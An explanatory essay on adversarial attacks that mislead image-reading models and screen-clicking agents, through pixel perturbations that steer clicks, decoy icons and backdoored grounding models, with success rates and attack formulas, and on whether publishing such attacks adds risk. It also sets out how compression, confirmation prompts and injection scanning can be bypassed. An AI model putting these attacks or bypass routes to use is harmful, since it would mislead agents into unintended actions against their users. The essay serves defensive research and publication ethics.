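# Publishing attacks on multimodal AI models: what a laboratory-only restriction prevents, and when disclosure adds risk

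## Attacks on image-reading models and the question of disclosure

A multimodal large language model (MLLM) is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes sound or video, as input. A user can give it a photograph and ask what is in it, or a screenshot and ask where to click. Researchers have found many ways to make these models fail by altering the image, often too slightly for a person to notice. They publish their findings so that people who build and use the models know how they fail, but people who want to attack the models can read the same papers.

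*Adversarial Robustness for Visual Grounding of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Gao, Bai and colleagues, 2024), a running example here, showed how to make an MLLM misjudge where objects are in an image. The most disruptive attack cut the share of objects that the model located correctly from about 81% to 23%. The researchers say they kept every experiment in the laboratory and do not support real use of the attack. Anyone can download the paper for free, equations included, which is normal for machine learning research and broke no rule. But the laboratory restriction binds only the researchers who wrote it.

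### From pixels to a click

A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel holds three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. The first part of an MLLM to process them is the vision encoder, a neural network that typically cuts the grid into square patches and turns each patch into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Tian, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *PixelOne*, use patches 32 pixels wide, so a full-HD screenshot yields about 2,000 of them. The model combines these embeddings with those of the user's words, and its language component then produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, write the sequence as three functions:

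$$Z_i = E_i(X_i), \qquad Z_{\text{joint}} = f_{\text{fuse}}(Z_1, \dots, Z_n), \qquad Y = g(Z_{\text{joint}})$$

Here $X_i$ is one input, such as the image or the question, $E_i$ is the encoder for that kind of input, $f_{\text{fuse}}$ combines the results, and $g$ generates the output $Y$. The language component works on the encoded image, not the pixels. If the encoder turns a picture of a dog into numbers that normally represent a car, every later step processes the picture as a car.

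Visual grounding means locating the object or screen element that a phrase refers to. Given a photograph and the words "the dog on the left", a model returns a box around the dog. Many MLLMs generate this box as text, just as they generate any other words, using four numbers for its corners. The same method works for screens. *Towards GUI Agents* (2026) gives the example `lclick [42,180,120,250]`, which means a left click inside a box, with coordinates on a scale from 0 to 1,000 in each direction.

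Gao and colleagues worked with photographs, but much of the current work on grounding concerns screens, because of GUI agents. These programs take a screenshot of a graphical user interface and then click, type and scroll to carry out a task for the user. An agent has to match phrases like "the blue submit button" or "the red close button in the settings menu", both examples from *GoClick* (2026), to the right control among many small ones that look alike. *OmegaUse* (2026) describes grounding as a core bottleneck for these agents. The agent also acts on the location it identifies. In the test set-up of *JarvisGUI* (2026), a study of agents that work across several devices, one model's only tool is a left click at coordinates x and y. It cannot decline to click, and its instructions are to guess the most likely spot if it is unsure.

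The best model that Tian and colleagues trained hits the right element 83.8% of the time on average across four benchmarks, and takes 0.43 seconds per click. So roughly one click in six misses even without an attacker, and at that speed a user is unlikely to check each one. Unlike a misplaced box around a dog in an image, a wrong click can take an action, such as submitting a form.

### Changing the image

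An adversarial perturbation is a small, computed change to an input that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023), Zhao, Pang and colleagues perturbed a picture of an avocado-shaped armchair that the captioning model BLIP-2 had described correctly. BLIP-2 then captioned it as a pencil drawing of a sports car. This was a targeted attack because they had picked the sports car in advance, whereas an untargeted attack aims for any wrong answer.

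The word "small" needs a number, and that number is the perturbation budget: the largest change allowed to any pixel, often out of 255. With a budget of 16/255, the one Gao and colleagues used, a colour value of 120 can end up anywhere between 104 and 136. Written out, an untargeted attack looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\big(F(X+\delta),\, Y_{\text{true}}\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

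where $F$ is the model, $L$ measures how far its output lies from the correct answer, $\varepsilon$ is the budget, and the symbol $\|\delta\|_\infty$ stands for the largest change to any single value. For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises the distance to an answer of their own choosing. Papers tend to call changes within such budgets imperceptible, though strictly the budget limits numbers and not what a person notices.

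Much smaller budgets can be enough. *VEAttack* (2025) used a budget of 2/255 and disturbed only the vision encoder, yet it cut an object-locating system's accuracy from 48.2% to 27.1% on one standard set of photographs. That system is simpler than an MLLM, but it relies on CLIP, a publicly available image-and-text model whose encoder many MLLMs use. Jain and colleagues name inherited encoder weaknesses of this kind as one reason MLLMs are vulnerable.

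An attacker's options depend heavily on access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker knows the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, and can calculate which pixel changes do the most damage. Gao and colleagues assumed white-box access to their target, MiniGPT-v2. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's answers, like a customer who sends photographs to a paid service. A common workaround is to compute the pixel changes on an openly available model, called a surrogate, and hope that they also work on the target. Attacks that work on both are said to transfer. Zhao, Pang and their co-authors used CLIP as a surrogate against several larger models. Most work in the field concerns images or video, including 58 of the 65 works that Jain and colleagues catalogue in detail. Of those 65, 36 assume black-box access, 16 assume white-box access, and the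 other 13 fall in between or mix the two.

A recent attack on screen agents depended heavily on access to the target model. *MissClick* (Ran and Zhao, 2026) exploits the fact that many grounding models write coordinates digit by digit, so changing the hundreds digit by one moves the click by a tenth of the screen. In the paper's illustration, a perturbed web page sends the click to the checkout button when the user asked for the quantity field. With white-box access and a perturbation budget of 16/255, Ran and Zhao moved clicks onto a chosen element in 44.86% of attempts on one model and 62.67% on a second. When they reused each model's images on the other without recomputing them, success dropped to 3.37% and 8.71%.

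An open-weight model, such as MiniGPT-v2, is one whose parameters anyone can download. Its developers cannot recall or update the copies that people already have. A deployed model is one that people outside the developer or research team use, such as the model inside a shopping assistant. A model can be both, since a company can build its shopping assistant on a downloaded model. If the company leaves the parameters unchanged, an attacker can download the assistant's main component and have something close to white-box access without access to the company's servers.

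### Harm from the experiment and harm from the paper

Research on attacks can hurt people in two ways, and they have little to do with each other.

One source of harm is the experiment itself. A team that sends thousands of altered images to a commercial service may run up the provider's costs, corrupt the system's state, or degrade the service for other customers. A team that tests a misdirected agent on a live shop may place a real order. These harms happen during the work, and researchers can prevent most of them by choosing where to run it. Gao and colleagues attacked a downloadable model on public benchmark photographs, so their experiment put almost nobody at risk.

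Publishing an attack can also cause harm when strangers use the paper, possibly years later. This risk depends on what the paper contains, regardless of where the researchers ran their tests. Even a perfectly contained experiment can produce a paper that is very useful to attackers.

Research venues already treat the risks of doing research separately from the risks of publishing it. USENIX, which runs a major computer security conference, requires authors to consider how their procedures affected each group of people and how publication may affect them "now and in the future". Authors must then justify both the decision to do the research and the decision to publish it, and USENIX warns that sometimes the most ethical path is to finish the work and not publish. The *Code of Ethics* of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has separate headings for harms from the research process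 and harmful consequences in society. The machine learning journal TMLR makes a similar division, and its *Ethics Guidelines* use a new adversarial attack as their example of a method that could give malicious people an unfair advantage. The journal expects such papers to include a discussion of defences.

A laboratory-only statement like the one Gao and colleagues wrote covers the risk of the experiment but does not reduce the risk of publishing it.

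Other researchers later built on their attack. Zhao, Chen and Wang (2025), in *On the Robustness of GUI Grounding Models Against Image Attacks*, cited the paper, extended the same kind of attack from photographs to screen-clicking models, and put their code online. Ran and Zhao then used a version of that attack as a baseline and beat it by about 17 percentage points on one model and 31 on the other. In roughly two years, the research moved from misplaced boxes on photographs to misdirected clicks on checkout buttons. Everyone involved was a researcher, and Ran and Zhao worked offline on public models. This history is therefore good evidence that others pick up a published attack and strengthen it, but it provides no evidence that criminals do.

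### Dual use

Research is dual use when it can serve both protection and harm. The term comes from biosecurity and weapons non-proliferation, where a laboratory might study a pathogen to make a vaccine and also learn how to make the pathogen more dangerous. Nearly all research is dual use in a loose sense, since almost any knowledge can be used to do some damage, and definitions differ on how much to include. *Dual use issues in the field of Natural Language Generation* (2025) adopts a broad definition over a narrow one that covers only the intentional, harmful reuse of a technology.

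*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) argues for basing safeguards on what a piece of research could enable, whatever its purpose. This argument fits adversarial perturbations well because no version of the method works only for developers. A developer who wants to know how badly a grounding model can fail has to search for the image that makes it fail worst, and an attacker runs the same search.

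Researchers often acknowledge that their work could be misused but do little to prevent it. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) reviews 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Researchers recognised that their work was dual use in 31 of these papers, but only seven of the 31 included a specific countermeasure, such as reporting the weakness to the developer, limiting who could get the tools, or giving defenders advice specific to language models.

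There are two broad camps on whether to publish attacks at all. The first holds that publication helps attackers. *Mako* (2026) describes an AI agent that starts from a web address and produces a working break-in. The researchers had planned to release everything, but after seeing the results they withheld the code and the attack recipes because releasing them "would help attackers more than defenders". Experts might work out an attack for themselves, so the worry is more that a finished tool would let many people do quickly what few could do before.

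The second camp holds that secrecy mainly leaves defenders uninformed. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) defends publication because determined attackers could find the weakness independently, while the people running the models would not know to look for it. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace the idea to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay safe even after the enemy has captured its design. They argue that the flaw in a system is the vulnerability itself, which exists whether or not anyone describes an attack on it. Publication also teaches the designers of other systems what to avoid. They concede that hiding a design makes an attacker's job harder, but they object to relying on it.

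In practice, the camps disagree less than they seem to. The Mako team published its method but withheld the tools. Hall and colleagues favour telling the developer first and the public later over releasing everything at once. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) criticises the field for rewarding attack papers more than defences, but does not object to attack papers as such. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, reports no uniform norm, with some teams releasing their code openly and others holding it back for a time.

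Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts, such as whether attackers would have found or used the method anyway, and whether defenders can do anything once they learn of it. On the second question, image-reading models differ from the software that shaped the security field's habits. A company that runs its own service can change the model behind it. The developer of an open-weight model can release a corrected version, but existing copies keep the flaw until their users replace them.

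## What a grounding attack experiment does and shows

A grounding attack experiment compares a model's scores on images with known correct answers before and after researchers alter the images within a fixed limit. Gao and colleagues presented theirs in 2024 at a workshop of ICLR, a large machine learning conference, and believed it was the first on the grounding ability of MLLMs. They attacked the seven-billion-parameter version of MiniGPT-v2 and knew all of its parameters. The images came from RefCOCO, RefCOCO+ and RefCOCOg, three public collections of photographs that pair a phrase describing an object with the correct box around it.

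### When a box counts as correct

A model's box almost never matches the correct one to the pixel, so researchers need a rule for how close is close enough. Gao and colleagues used a common one, intersection over union (IoU):

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area that both boxes share}}{\text{area that the two boxes cover together}}$$

IoU runs from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. A prediction counts as correct if its IoU is above 0.5.

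Suppose the correct box is 100 by 100 pixels, and the model returns a box of the same size 25 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 7,500 pixels and together cover 12,500, so the score is 0.6 and the answer counts as correct. With a shift of 50 pixels, they share 5,000 out of 15,000, so the score is 0.33 and the answer counts as wrong. The answer stops counting as correct at a shift of about 33 pixels.

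This rule works better for locating objects in photographs than for judging clicks. A box that is 40 pixels off scores 0.43 and counts as wrong, yet its centre still lies on the object, so an agent that clicked there would hit it. Some of the failures that Gao and colleagues counted may be near misses like this, but their accuracy figures do not distinguish a box that is slightly off from one on the far side of the picture. Studies of screen agents usually measure more directly whether the click landed inside the right element.

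### Three ways to mislocate an object

Gao and colleagues pursued three aims. With untargeted attacks, they tried to make the model's box wrong in any way. With the "exclusive" attack, they tried to make the model return the same box, in the top left corner, for every object. With the "permuted" attack, they tried to shuffle the boxes within a picture so that, for example, a request for the dog returns the box around the ball.

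MiniGPT-v2 writes its boxes as text, so it assigns a probability to each possible box. An attack that wants a particular box $b^{*}$ looks for the pixel changes $\delta$ that make this box as probable as possible:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \log p\big(b^{*} \mid X+\delta,\; t\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \tfrac{16}{255}$$

Here $X$ is the photograph and $t$ is the user's phrase. One untargeted version makes the correct box as improbable as possible. The other pushes the vision encoder's output as far as possible from its normal value, without using boxes or phrases.

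| Attack | What the percentage counts | Original images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, through the encoder | Objects located correctly | 81.2% | 23.2% |
| Untargeted, through the box text | Objects located correctly | 81.2% | 33.9% |
| Exclusive | Objects sent to the one chosen box | 0.1% | 61.8% |
| Permuted | Objects sent to another object's box | 8.9% | 30.1% |

The 33.9% is the paper's stated average, but the eight results behind it average 38.9%, so the printed figure is probably a slip. The encoder attack is stronger by either figure. Gao and colleagues suggest this is because it damages the image features directly, whereas the other attack mainly affects how the model writes its answer. An attacker using the encoder also needs less knowledge than they assumed for the study as a whole, because the attack's formula involves neither the language component nor the user's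 phrase. This matters for any product that combines a public encoder with a private language model.

The exclusive attack directs the model to a box in the top left corner that covers 4% of the image and will often contain nothing of interest. It looks impressive because the model almost never chose that corner without the attack. The permuted attack moves the model from one real object to another, which is closer to what someone with a specific harm in mind would want, but it was much less reliable. The model returned the wrong object's box 8.9% of the time on unaltered photographs, and the attack raised that rate by about 21 percentage points.

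Gao and colleagues tested one model, with full knowledge of it. They did not try the altered images on a model whose parameters they lacked, or on any deployed product. They changed image files, not physical scenes in front of a camera, and they tested no defence, not even re-saving the image at lower quality. They also did not compare their perturbations with random noise of the same size. However, when Zhao and colleagues later applied blur, noise and changes of colour and contrast to screenshots, the accuracy of two screen-clicking models fell by at most about five points, so random damage is unlikely to explain the attack's success.

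The experiment therefore shows that a model can locate objects well in ordinary photographs and still fail on nearly identical ones, if someone who knows its parameters chooses the changes. It does not measure how often the attack would work for people who don't know them.

### Misdirected clicks

Zhao and colleagues used the same budget of 16/255 to attack models that click on screens, and found it hard to control where a click would land. Their target was a patch covering 0.04% of the image, smaller than most icons. With high-resolution screenshots, clicks landed on the target in 0.4% of attempts on OS-Atlas and 9.9% on UGround. The attack succeeded often only on SeeClick, an older model that works at low resolution, where the rate was 76%.

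Ran and Zhao attacked the same versions of OS-Atlas and UGround, each with about seven billion parameters, and again assumed white-box access. They used ScreenSpot-v2, a public set of 1,272 tasks on desktop, web and phone screens, and picked real buttons, fields and icons elsewhere on the same screen as targets. Half of these targets covered more than 0.8% of the screen, about twenty times the area of the earlier patch, so part of their higher success comes from easier targets. But when they ran the older kind of targeted attack on the same targets, it succeeded in only 13% of attempts on OS-Atlas and 16% on UGround, compared with 45% and 63% for the new attack. Most of the improvement therefore came from the method, which prioritizes the digits that move a click furthest.

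When any wrong click counted as success, Ran and Zhao succeeded in 75% of attempts on OS-Atlas and 73% on UGround. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 accuracy figures, because Ran and Zhao attacked only tasks that the model had done correctly and counted how many the attack spoiled. By roughly the same measure, the 2024 attack spoiled about 71% of correct answers, as accuracy fell from 81.2% to 23.2%. Untargeted attacks with full access were already very effective in 2024, and the main advance since then has been in making the model click where the attacker chooses.

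The attack was weaker but still worked at 4/255, a quarter of the usual budget. Ran and Zhao spoiled about 54% of clicks on both models, and steered 25% of them to the chosen element on OS-Atlas and 35% on UGround. Distance also affected steering, which succeeded 32% of the time on OS-Atlas and 52% on UGround for the quarter of tasks whose target was furthest from the correct element.

Ordinary image processing weakened the attack far more. Ran and Zhao saved the altered screenshots as JPEG files at a common quality setting, or blurred them slightly, before giving them to the model. Either step cut steering to below 5% and untargeted success to between 13% and 21% on both models. The processing also lowered accuracy on normal screenshots by up to five points. They warn that this defense works only against an attacker who has not planned for it, since someone who knew about the compression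 could include it when computing the perturbation.

Steering clicks to a chosen target rarely worked on a model other than the one used to compute the images, but simply disrupting clicks worked more often. Images that Ran and Zhao computed on UGround spoiled 39% of clicks on OS-Atlas, and the cruder attack through the encoder spoiled 55%. In the other direction, the rates were 17% and 14%. Both models build on Qwen2-VL, so this was a fairly favourable case for transfer. An attacker without the target model's parameters might make it miss fairly often, but could seldom choose where it clicks.

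### Decoy icons

Screen agents can also be misled without hidden pixel changes. In *Are GUI Agents Focused Enough?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) pasted ordinary icons onto screenshots to see whether agents would click on them by mistake. A language model proposed each icon's appearance and position, and software then found a similar icon in a large collection taken from real apps and websites. The icons could not cover the correct element or look too much like it. The method is black-box because it uses only the position of the agent's click.

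Yang and colleagues tested 19 models on 885 screenshots. They chose the icons by trial and error on one of two openly available models, UI-TARS-1.5-7B or GUI-Owl-7B, then used those icons to attack all 19, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, a commercial model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The table gives results for icons chosen on UI-TARS, counting only screenshots on which the attacked model had originally clicked correctly.

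| Victim model | Missed, with random icons | Missed, with chosen decoys | Clicked on a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.2% | 22.2% | 15.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 33.0% | 23.7% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 23.4% | 51.7% | 23.3% |

The last column is the most informative. An agent may miss the right button because general clutter confused it, and random icons cause some misses this way, but agents hardly ever clicked on the random icons themselves. With chosen decoys, many of the wrong clicks landed on the decoy. Yang and colleagues also kept testing after the first success on each screenshot. In those later attempts, UI-TARS clicked on a chosen decoy 23% of the time and on a random icon less than 1% of the time.

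These rates come from a test that favored the attacker. An attack counted as successful if any of up to 15 attempts worked, and icons from earlier rounds stayed on the screen while the search added more. With a single attempt, Yang and colleagues made UI-TARS miss about 6% of the time and GUI-Owl about 11%. The first three attempts together produced a miss rate of 7% on Claude. An attacker who has to publish one version of a page and cannot test it on the victim's agent should expect rates closer to these.

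Bigger models were not reliably safer. In the general-purpose Qwen3-VL family, the miss rate fell from about 38% for the smallest model to 25% for the largest. But in OpenCUA, a family trained specifically to operate computers, the larger model's miss rate was about 58%, compared with 52% for the smaller one.

A person can see a decoy more easily than a perturbation, though the decoy may seem to belong on the screen. A decoy icon should survive compression and resizing much better than a pattern of tiny pixel changes because it is an ordinary graphic, but Yang and colleagues did not measure this. They used edited screenshots, not live pages, so clicking a decoy had no effect.

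### From a wrong location to a harm

A mislocated object is a wrong answer, and several other things have to go wrong before it hurts anyone. For a screen agent, the chain can be written as a product in which each factor assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{image arrives}) \times P(\text{wrong click}) \times P(\text{click matters}) \times P(\text{nobody stops it})$$

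The attack success rates above estimate only the second factor, mostly under conditions that favour the attacker.

**The image has to arrive intact.** Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* recommends that developers shrink screenshots before sending them to the model, because this makes clicks more accurate. Shrinking blends neighbouring pixels, so it would probably weaken a perturbation much as blurring does. A service that compresses its screenshots could reduce the steering rate on UGround from 63% to about 4%, if the attacker had not prepared for compression. A 4% rate may still be useful to an attacker whose image reaches thousands of agents.

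The attacker also has to control the right pixels. Ran and Zhao altered whole screenshots, including parts of a desktop that no website can touch. Anyone with that much control has simpler options. In *Visual Confused Deputy*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) assumed that an attacker had taken over the program that passes screenshots to the model, and they swapped the pictures of two buttons. The owner of a web page also has a simpler option, since they can already make its buttons do anything. Perturbations and decoys would help an attacker most when they can place an image on somebody else's page, such as an advertisement or a product photo. Neither Ran and Zhao nor Yang and colleagues restricted their changes to an area like that.

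Both teams also knew the user's instruction. Ran and Zhao computed each perturbation for one screenshot and one instruction, and Yang and colleagues gave their search the instruction and the position of the correct element. A real attacker would have to guess the instruction, which is easy on a login page, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, and much harder on a page with fifty links.

**A wrong click causes serious harm only if it lands on a control with real consequences and the agent has permission to use it.** Much of a typical screen does nothing when clicked, so an untargeted attack will often just waste the agent's time. In the button-swapping demonstration by Liu and colleagues, an agent working for a company's security team tried to acknowledge an alert and instead clicked an administrator's button for resetting credentials. That click opened a dialog, and many dangerous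 actions also require a second click. The second click may offer little protection, though. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) lists a known failure in which agents treat "Confirm Delete" the same way as "Next".

Agents can do this kind of damage without any attacker. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on the security of agents that use software tools, mentions overwritten files, messages to the wrong people and wrong steps taken after an agent misreads the screen. Sherwood News reported in early 2025 that Operator, an early screen agent, made mistakes such as emailing the wrong person in 13% of 100 sample tasks in OpenAI's own test. OpenAI's safeguards then cut the error rate by about 90%. An attacker can make such mistakes more frequent or choose which one happens.

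To stop harmful actions in time, developers rely heavily on having the agent ask the user first. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the documentation for Claude's screen-control feature, advises developers to have a person confirm financial transactions and other decisions with real consequences. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* describes similar prompts before critical actions. But if the agent itself decides when to ask, a grounding attack can bypass this safeguard. When a click meant for a quantity field lands on the checkout button, the agent doesn't ask, because it planned only to change the quantity, which needs no approval. Liu and colleagues make the general point that such self-checks are circular, because they depend on the same faulty reading of the screen.

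Filters for malicious text have a similar gap. Anthropic scans screenshots for indirect prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in a page, file or image that an AI system reads while working for someone else. A perturbation or a harmless-looking icon contains no instruction for such a scan to detect.

An independent check on each click is more promising. Liu and colleagues built one that separately examines the small area around the proposed click and the agent's stated reasons, then blocks the action if either looks dangerous. It takes about 14 milliseconds, and on 260 real screenshots it stopped 87% of simulated wrong clicks, but also about 11% of correct ones. The visual part cannot distinguish a harmless "Send" button from a harmful one, and they did not test the check against an attacker who alters the image to fool it as well as the agent.

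After every action, the agent can also compare the screen with what it expected, as *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* recommends. This would quickly reveal an unexpected checkout page, but it would come too late to prevent an irreversible deletion or payment. It also requires a new screenshot after each action. In the set-up that AWS documents, the application carries out the model's actions and returns a new screenshot on the next turn, and Anthropic notes that Claude often sends several actions in one turn. If the first click is wrong, the application could then carry out the remaining actions on a screen they weren't chosen for.

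For robots, the corresponding harm is a missed or mistaken object. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) warn in *IAG* that a robot could pick out an unwanted or dangerous object instead of the one its user named. Unless the attacker had access to the robot's image feed, a perturbation would first have to survive printing, lighting, distance and the camera, and the 2024 experiment provides no evidence about whether it would. Li and colleagues studied a different attack, in which the attacker trains a tampered model and puts it online for download. Their model loses less than 3% of its accuracy in normal use, but when an image contains a hidden signal specifying an object, the model locates that object. The attacker no longer has to guess the user's request, but somebody has to install the tampered model first.

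## What restricting an experiment to the laboratory prevents

In the two-sentence ethics statement of their grounding paper, Gao and colleagues write that they "restrict all experiments in the laboratory environment" and "do not support" using the attacks in real situations. Their stated purpose is to raise awareness and persuade practitioners to pay more attention to the robustness of visual grounding.

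The first of those phrases is a promise about the experiment that a reader can check against the rest of the paper. Gao and colleagues call MiniGPT-v2 their "sand-box", and their method involves no product, customer or live web page, so they kept the promise.

The phrase about use is much weaker, because researchers who do "not support" a use are not forbidding it, and they have little power to forbid it anyway.

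Even the stated purpose is a little vague about the harm. Gao and colleagues say they are concerned about the "availability" of MLLMs. In computer security, availability means a system works when its users need it, while integrity means nobody has tampered with its contents or results. Their untargeted attack arguably threatens availability, since it makes grounding nearly useless. But an attack that moves the box to a place the attacker chooses threatens integrity, which is more worrying for a program that clicks on things.

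The statement also leaves out three things that a reader would need in order to judge the publication:

- **Who was told.** Gao and colleagues do not mention contacting the developers of MiniGPT-v2 or anyone who builds on it. They may have done so without writing it down.
- **What was released.** The paper contains a formula for each attack and the settings of the search, so a specialist could rebuild the attacks without the original code. The ethics statement does not discuss this.
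- **Who could be harmed.** They name no group, such as people who use screen agents or work near robots. The appeal to "practitioners" is too broad to tell any particular company that it has a problem.

### Four settings that pass for a laboratory

The word "laboratory" has no fixed meaning in machine learning, where people use it for at least four quite different arrangements.

Gao and colleagues used a local copy of an open model. Their test involved no shared service, so it could not harm a provider or its other customers. Working locally also largely removes the need for permission. *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (Lent, Galinkin and colleagues, 2025) compares the habits of language-model researchers with those of cybersecurity researchers. By convention, security researchers should get explicit consent before testing a system on someone else's infrastructure, but they usually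 don't need it for software on their own machines, even if the licence forbids such probing.

A local model can still do damage elsewhere. If a researcher runs a screen agent on a private computer with internet access, it clicks on real websites.

Using an offline dataset prevents accidental purchases, because a misdirected click on a stored screenshot doesn't reach a real shop. The remaining risk is to people who appear in the data. Lent and colleagues cite as good practice a study of attacks that recover a model's training data. In that study, the researchers planted invented private records and tried to extract those, so that a successful attack would expose nobody. Researchers who study grounding could do the same by filling screenshots with made-up names and account numbers.

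Some researchers instead query a live commercial service from their own account. Other customers never receive the altered images, and the answers go only to the researcher. But the provider has not necessarily agreed to the test, which runs on its computers. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared eight attacks on six commercial models, using 1,000 pairs of images. If the researchers sent each altered image to each model once, they made 48,000 requests. Each request was for a description of at most 20 words, which is ordinary, billable use of the service, so the harm was probably slight.

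Researchers also differ in when they query the service. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026) built two versions of an attack that makes a model describe a picture as something else. In the first, they use an openly available model to find the vulnerable parts of an image and query the commercial target only in the final test. In the second, they query the target while building the attack, up to a fixed limit, and use its answers to shape the attack. They count the first version as needing zero queries to the target, excluding the final evaluation. An attack reported as using "zero queries" can therefore still have been tested on a live service.

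Live testing becomes more dangerous when the model can act. A wrong description of a photograph stays on the researcher's screen, but an agent that clicks the wrong place on a screen may send a message to a stranger. The researcher can reduce this risk by isolating the environment in which the model acts, for example by testing a commercial agent on a copy of an online shop hosted on the researcher's own server. The provider's computers still process the altered images, but the agent can't place a real order.

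The remaining option is a physical test without bystanders, such as a printed pattern in front of a camera in an empty room, or a robot in a fenced area. This protects passers-by but not the people taking part. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) reviewed seven papers on hats, clothing and glasses meant to hide the wearer from person detectors or face recognition. None discussed consent procedures or formal approval, although in the United States an institutional review board normally has to consider research on human subjects. Only one discussed possible harm to participants. Its researchers shone infrared light at people's faces and kept the number of volunteers small because of the medical risk.

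Albert and colleagues suspect that many of these researchers tested on themselves or their friends and did not think of them as study participants. They looked for papers with wide press coverage, so their review cannot show how common the problem is. It does show that even a small, private test with no bystanders can lack basic protections for the people in it.

### What five papers declare

The statements in recent attack papers vary a good deal. The two grounding papers, by Gao and colleagues and by Ran and Zhao, describe experiments confined to the laboratory. Three other papers from 2026, on attacks that make a model describe one picture as another, report tests on live commercial models: the study by Wang and colleagues, *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source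 MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026).

| Paper | Setting or purpose claimed | Live services queried | Released | Statement mentions telling developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Laboratory only | No | Formulas and settings | No |
| Ran and Zhao | Offline, public models and benchmark data | No | Complete algorithm | No |
| Nie and colleagues | For evaluating systems with authorisation | Yes, through an intermediary | Method and public code repository | No |
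| Wang and colleagues | A benchmark, not for "malicious exploitation" | Yes, through official interfaces | The attack, as a benchmark | No |
| Yuan and colleagues | For building defences, not "an offensive tool" | Yes, through vendors' interfaces | Code, settings and commands to reproduce the results | No |

Ran and Zhao describe confinement most clearly, stating that their study did not involve human participants, private user data, or "interactions with deployed third-party systems". A reviewer can check each item against the method more easily than a general claim that the work was confined to a laboratory. Unlike Gao and colleagues, they also acknowledge that others could misuse the technique. Yet despite confining the experiment tightly, they published the complete algorithm.

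The other three teams sent altered images to working services and, to their credit, do not claim to have stayed in a laboratory. Instead, they describe the attack's intended use. Nie and colleagues write that theirs is meant for controlled evaluation of systems "for which the evaluator has authorization". They reached 19 of their 26 models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, but do not say in their ethics statement whether they had authorisation themselves. An ordinary account lets a customer send images, but whether it also permits adversarial testing depends on each provider's terms.

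Yuan and colleagues give the most practical advice of the five. They argue that people should not rely on current image-reading models as the "sole verification step" for safety-critical decisions, which at least gives hospitals and factories something specific to change. They also say the release is not meant as a weapon against any specific deployed system, but that assurance is less useful because the same paper lists success rates for named products.

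None of the five ethics or impact statements mentions telling a developer about the weakness. The researchers may have done so privately, but readers can't know. The omission matters more for the three teams that tested commercial models, because they knew which companies were affected and those companies could change their services. Gao and colleagues found a weakness in a downloadable research model, where it was less obvious who could fix it.

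### How common the omissions are

Lent and colleagues examined a broader set of 80 peer-reviewed papers on the security of language technology, all from the ACL Anthology, the main archive of the field's conferences and journals. They searched for "security" together with terms for particular kinds of attack, but left out the words "attack" and "defense" to avoid biasing the results. Sixty of the papers date from 2019 to 2023 and twenty from 2024. They estimated that the sample included more than a third of the relevant papers at the field's main venues.

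For each paper, they first looked for a dedicated ethics section. If there was none, they read the sections where such a discussion usually appears, then searched the whole text for words beginning with "ethic". They found no discussion of ethics in 41 of the 80 papers. About 37% named misuse as a possible harm. None declared a coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which researchers report a weakness to those who can fix it and agree on a date before making it public.

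This count is generous because any paper with a dedicated ethics section passed, whatever the section contained. The two sentences by Gao and colleagues would have put their paper among the 49% that had any discussion. The share with a useful discussion must be lower.

Lent and colleagues found no paper that mentioned reporting its attack to a developer, but they could count only what researchers wrote down, so the zero doesn't show that nobody did. Many of the papers attacked old or home-made models, for which there was no obvious company to notify. Some attacked newer commercial models, including OpenAI's, and those papers also didn't state whether anyone had told the company. Nearly two thirds of the papers came with public code, which made their attacks easier to reproduce.

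The survey covers work on text, so its percentages do not apply directly to image attacks, but one difference it found is relevant. Researchers who studied backdoors, hidden triggers planted in a model during training, were the most likely to mention misuse. Those who studied adversarial attacks, the type most similar to the grounding attack, were the least likely. Lent and colleagues do not establish why. Perhaps researchers see a backdoor as sabotage from the start but are used to treating adversarial examples as a test of quality.

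They also found that researchers openly disagreed about whether this research carries any risk. Some asserted that their work had none, especially when proposing a defence. Others warned that attackers could study a published defence to get around it. With so little agreement on what counts as a harm, researchers can easily write that they kept their experiments in the laboratory, because this commits them only to something they have already done.

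### Whether confinement limits what attackers learn

Critics of laboratory-only statements usually argue that these statements restrict the experiment but not the knowledge, since the formulas are the same wherever the researchers ran their tests. The restriction on the original grounding experiments did not stop other researchers from extending the attack to screens.

Restricting an experiment to the laboratory does prevent it from producing one kind of knowledge. Someone who reads Gao and colleagues learns that the attack works on MiniGPT-v2, but not whether it works on any product. Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both report which commercial models were easiest to fool, which is useful to someone choosing a target.

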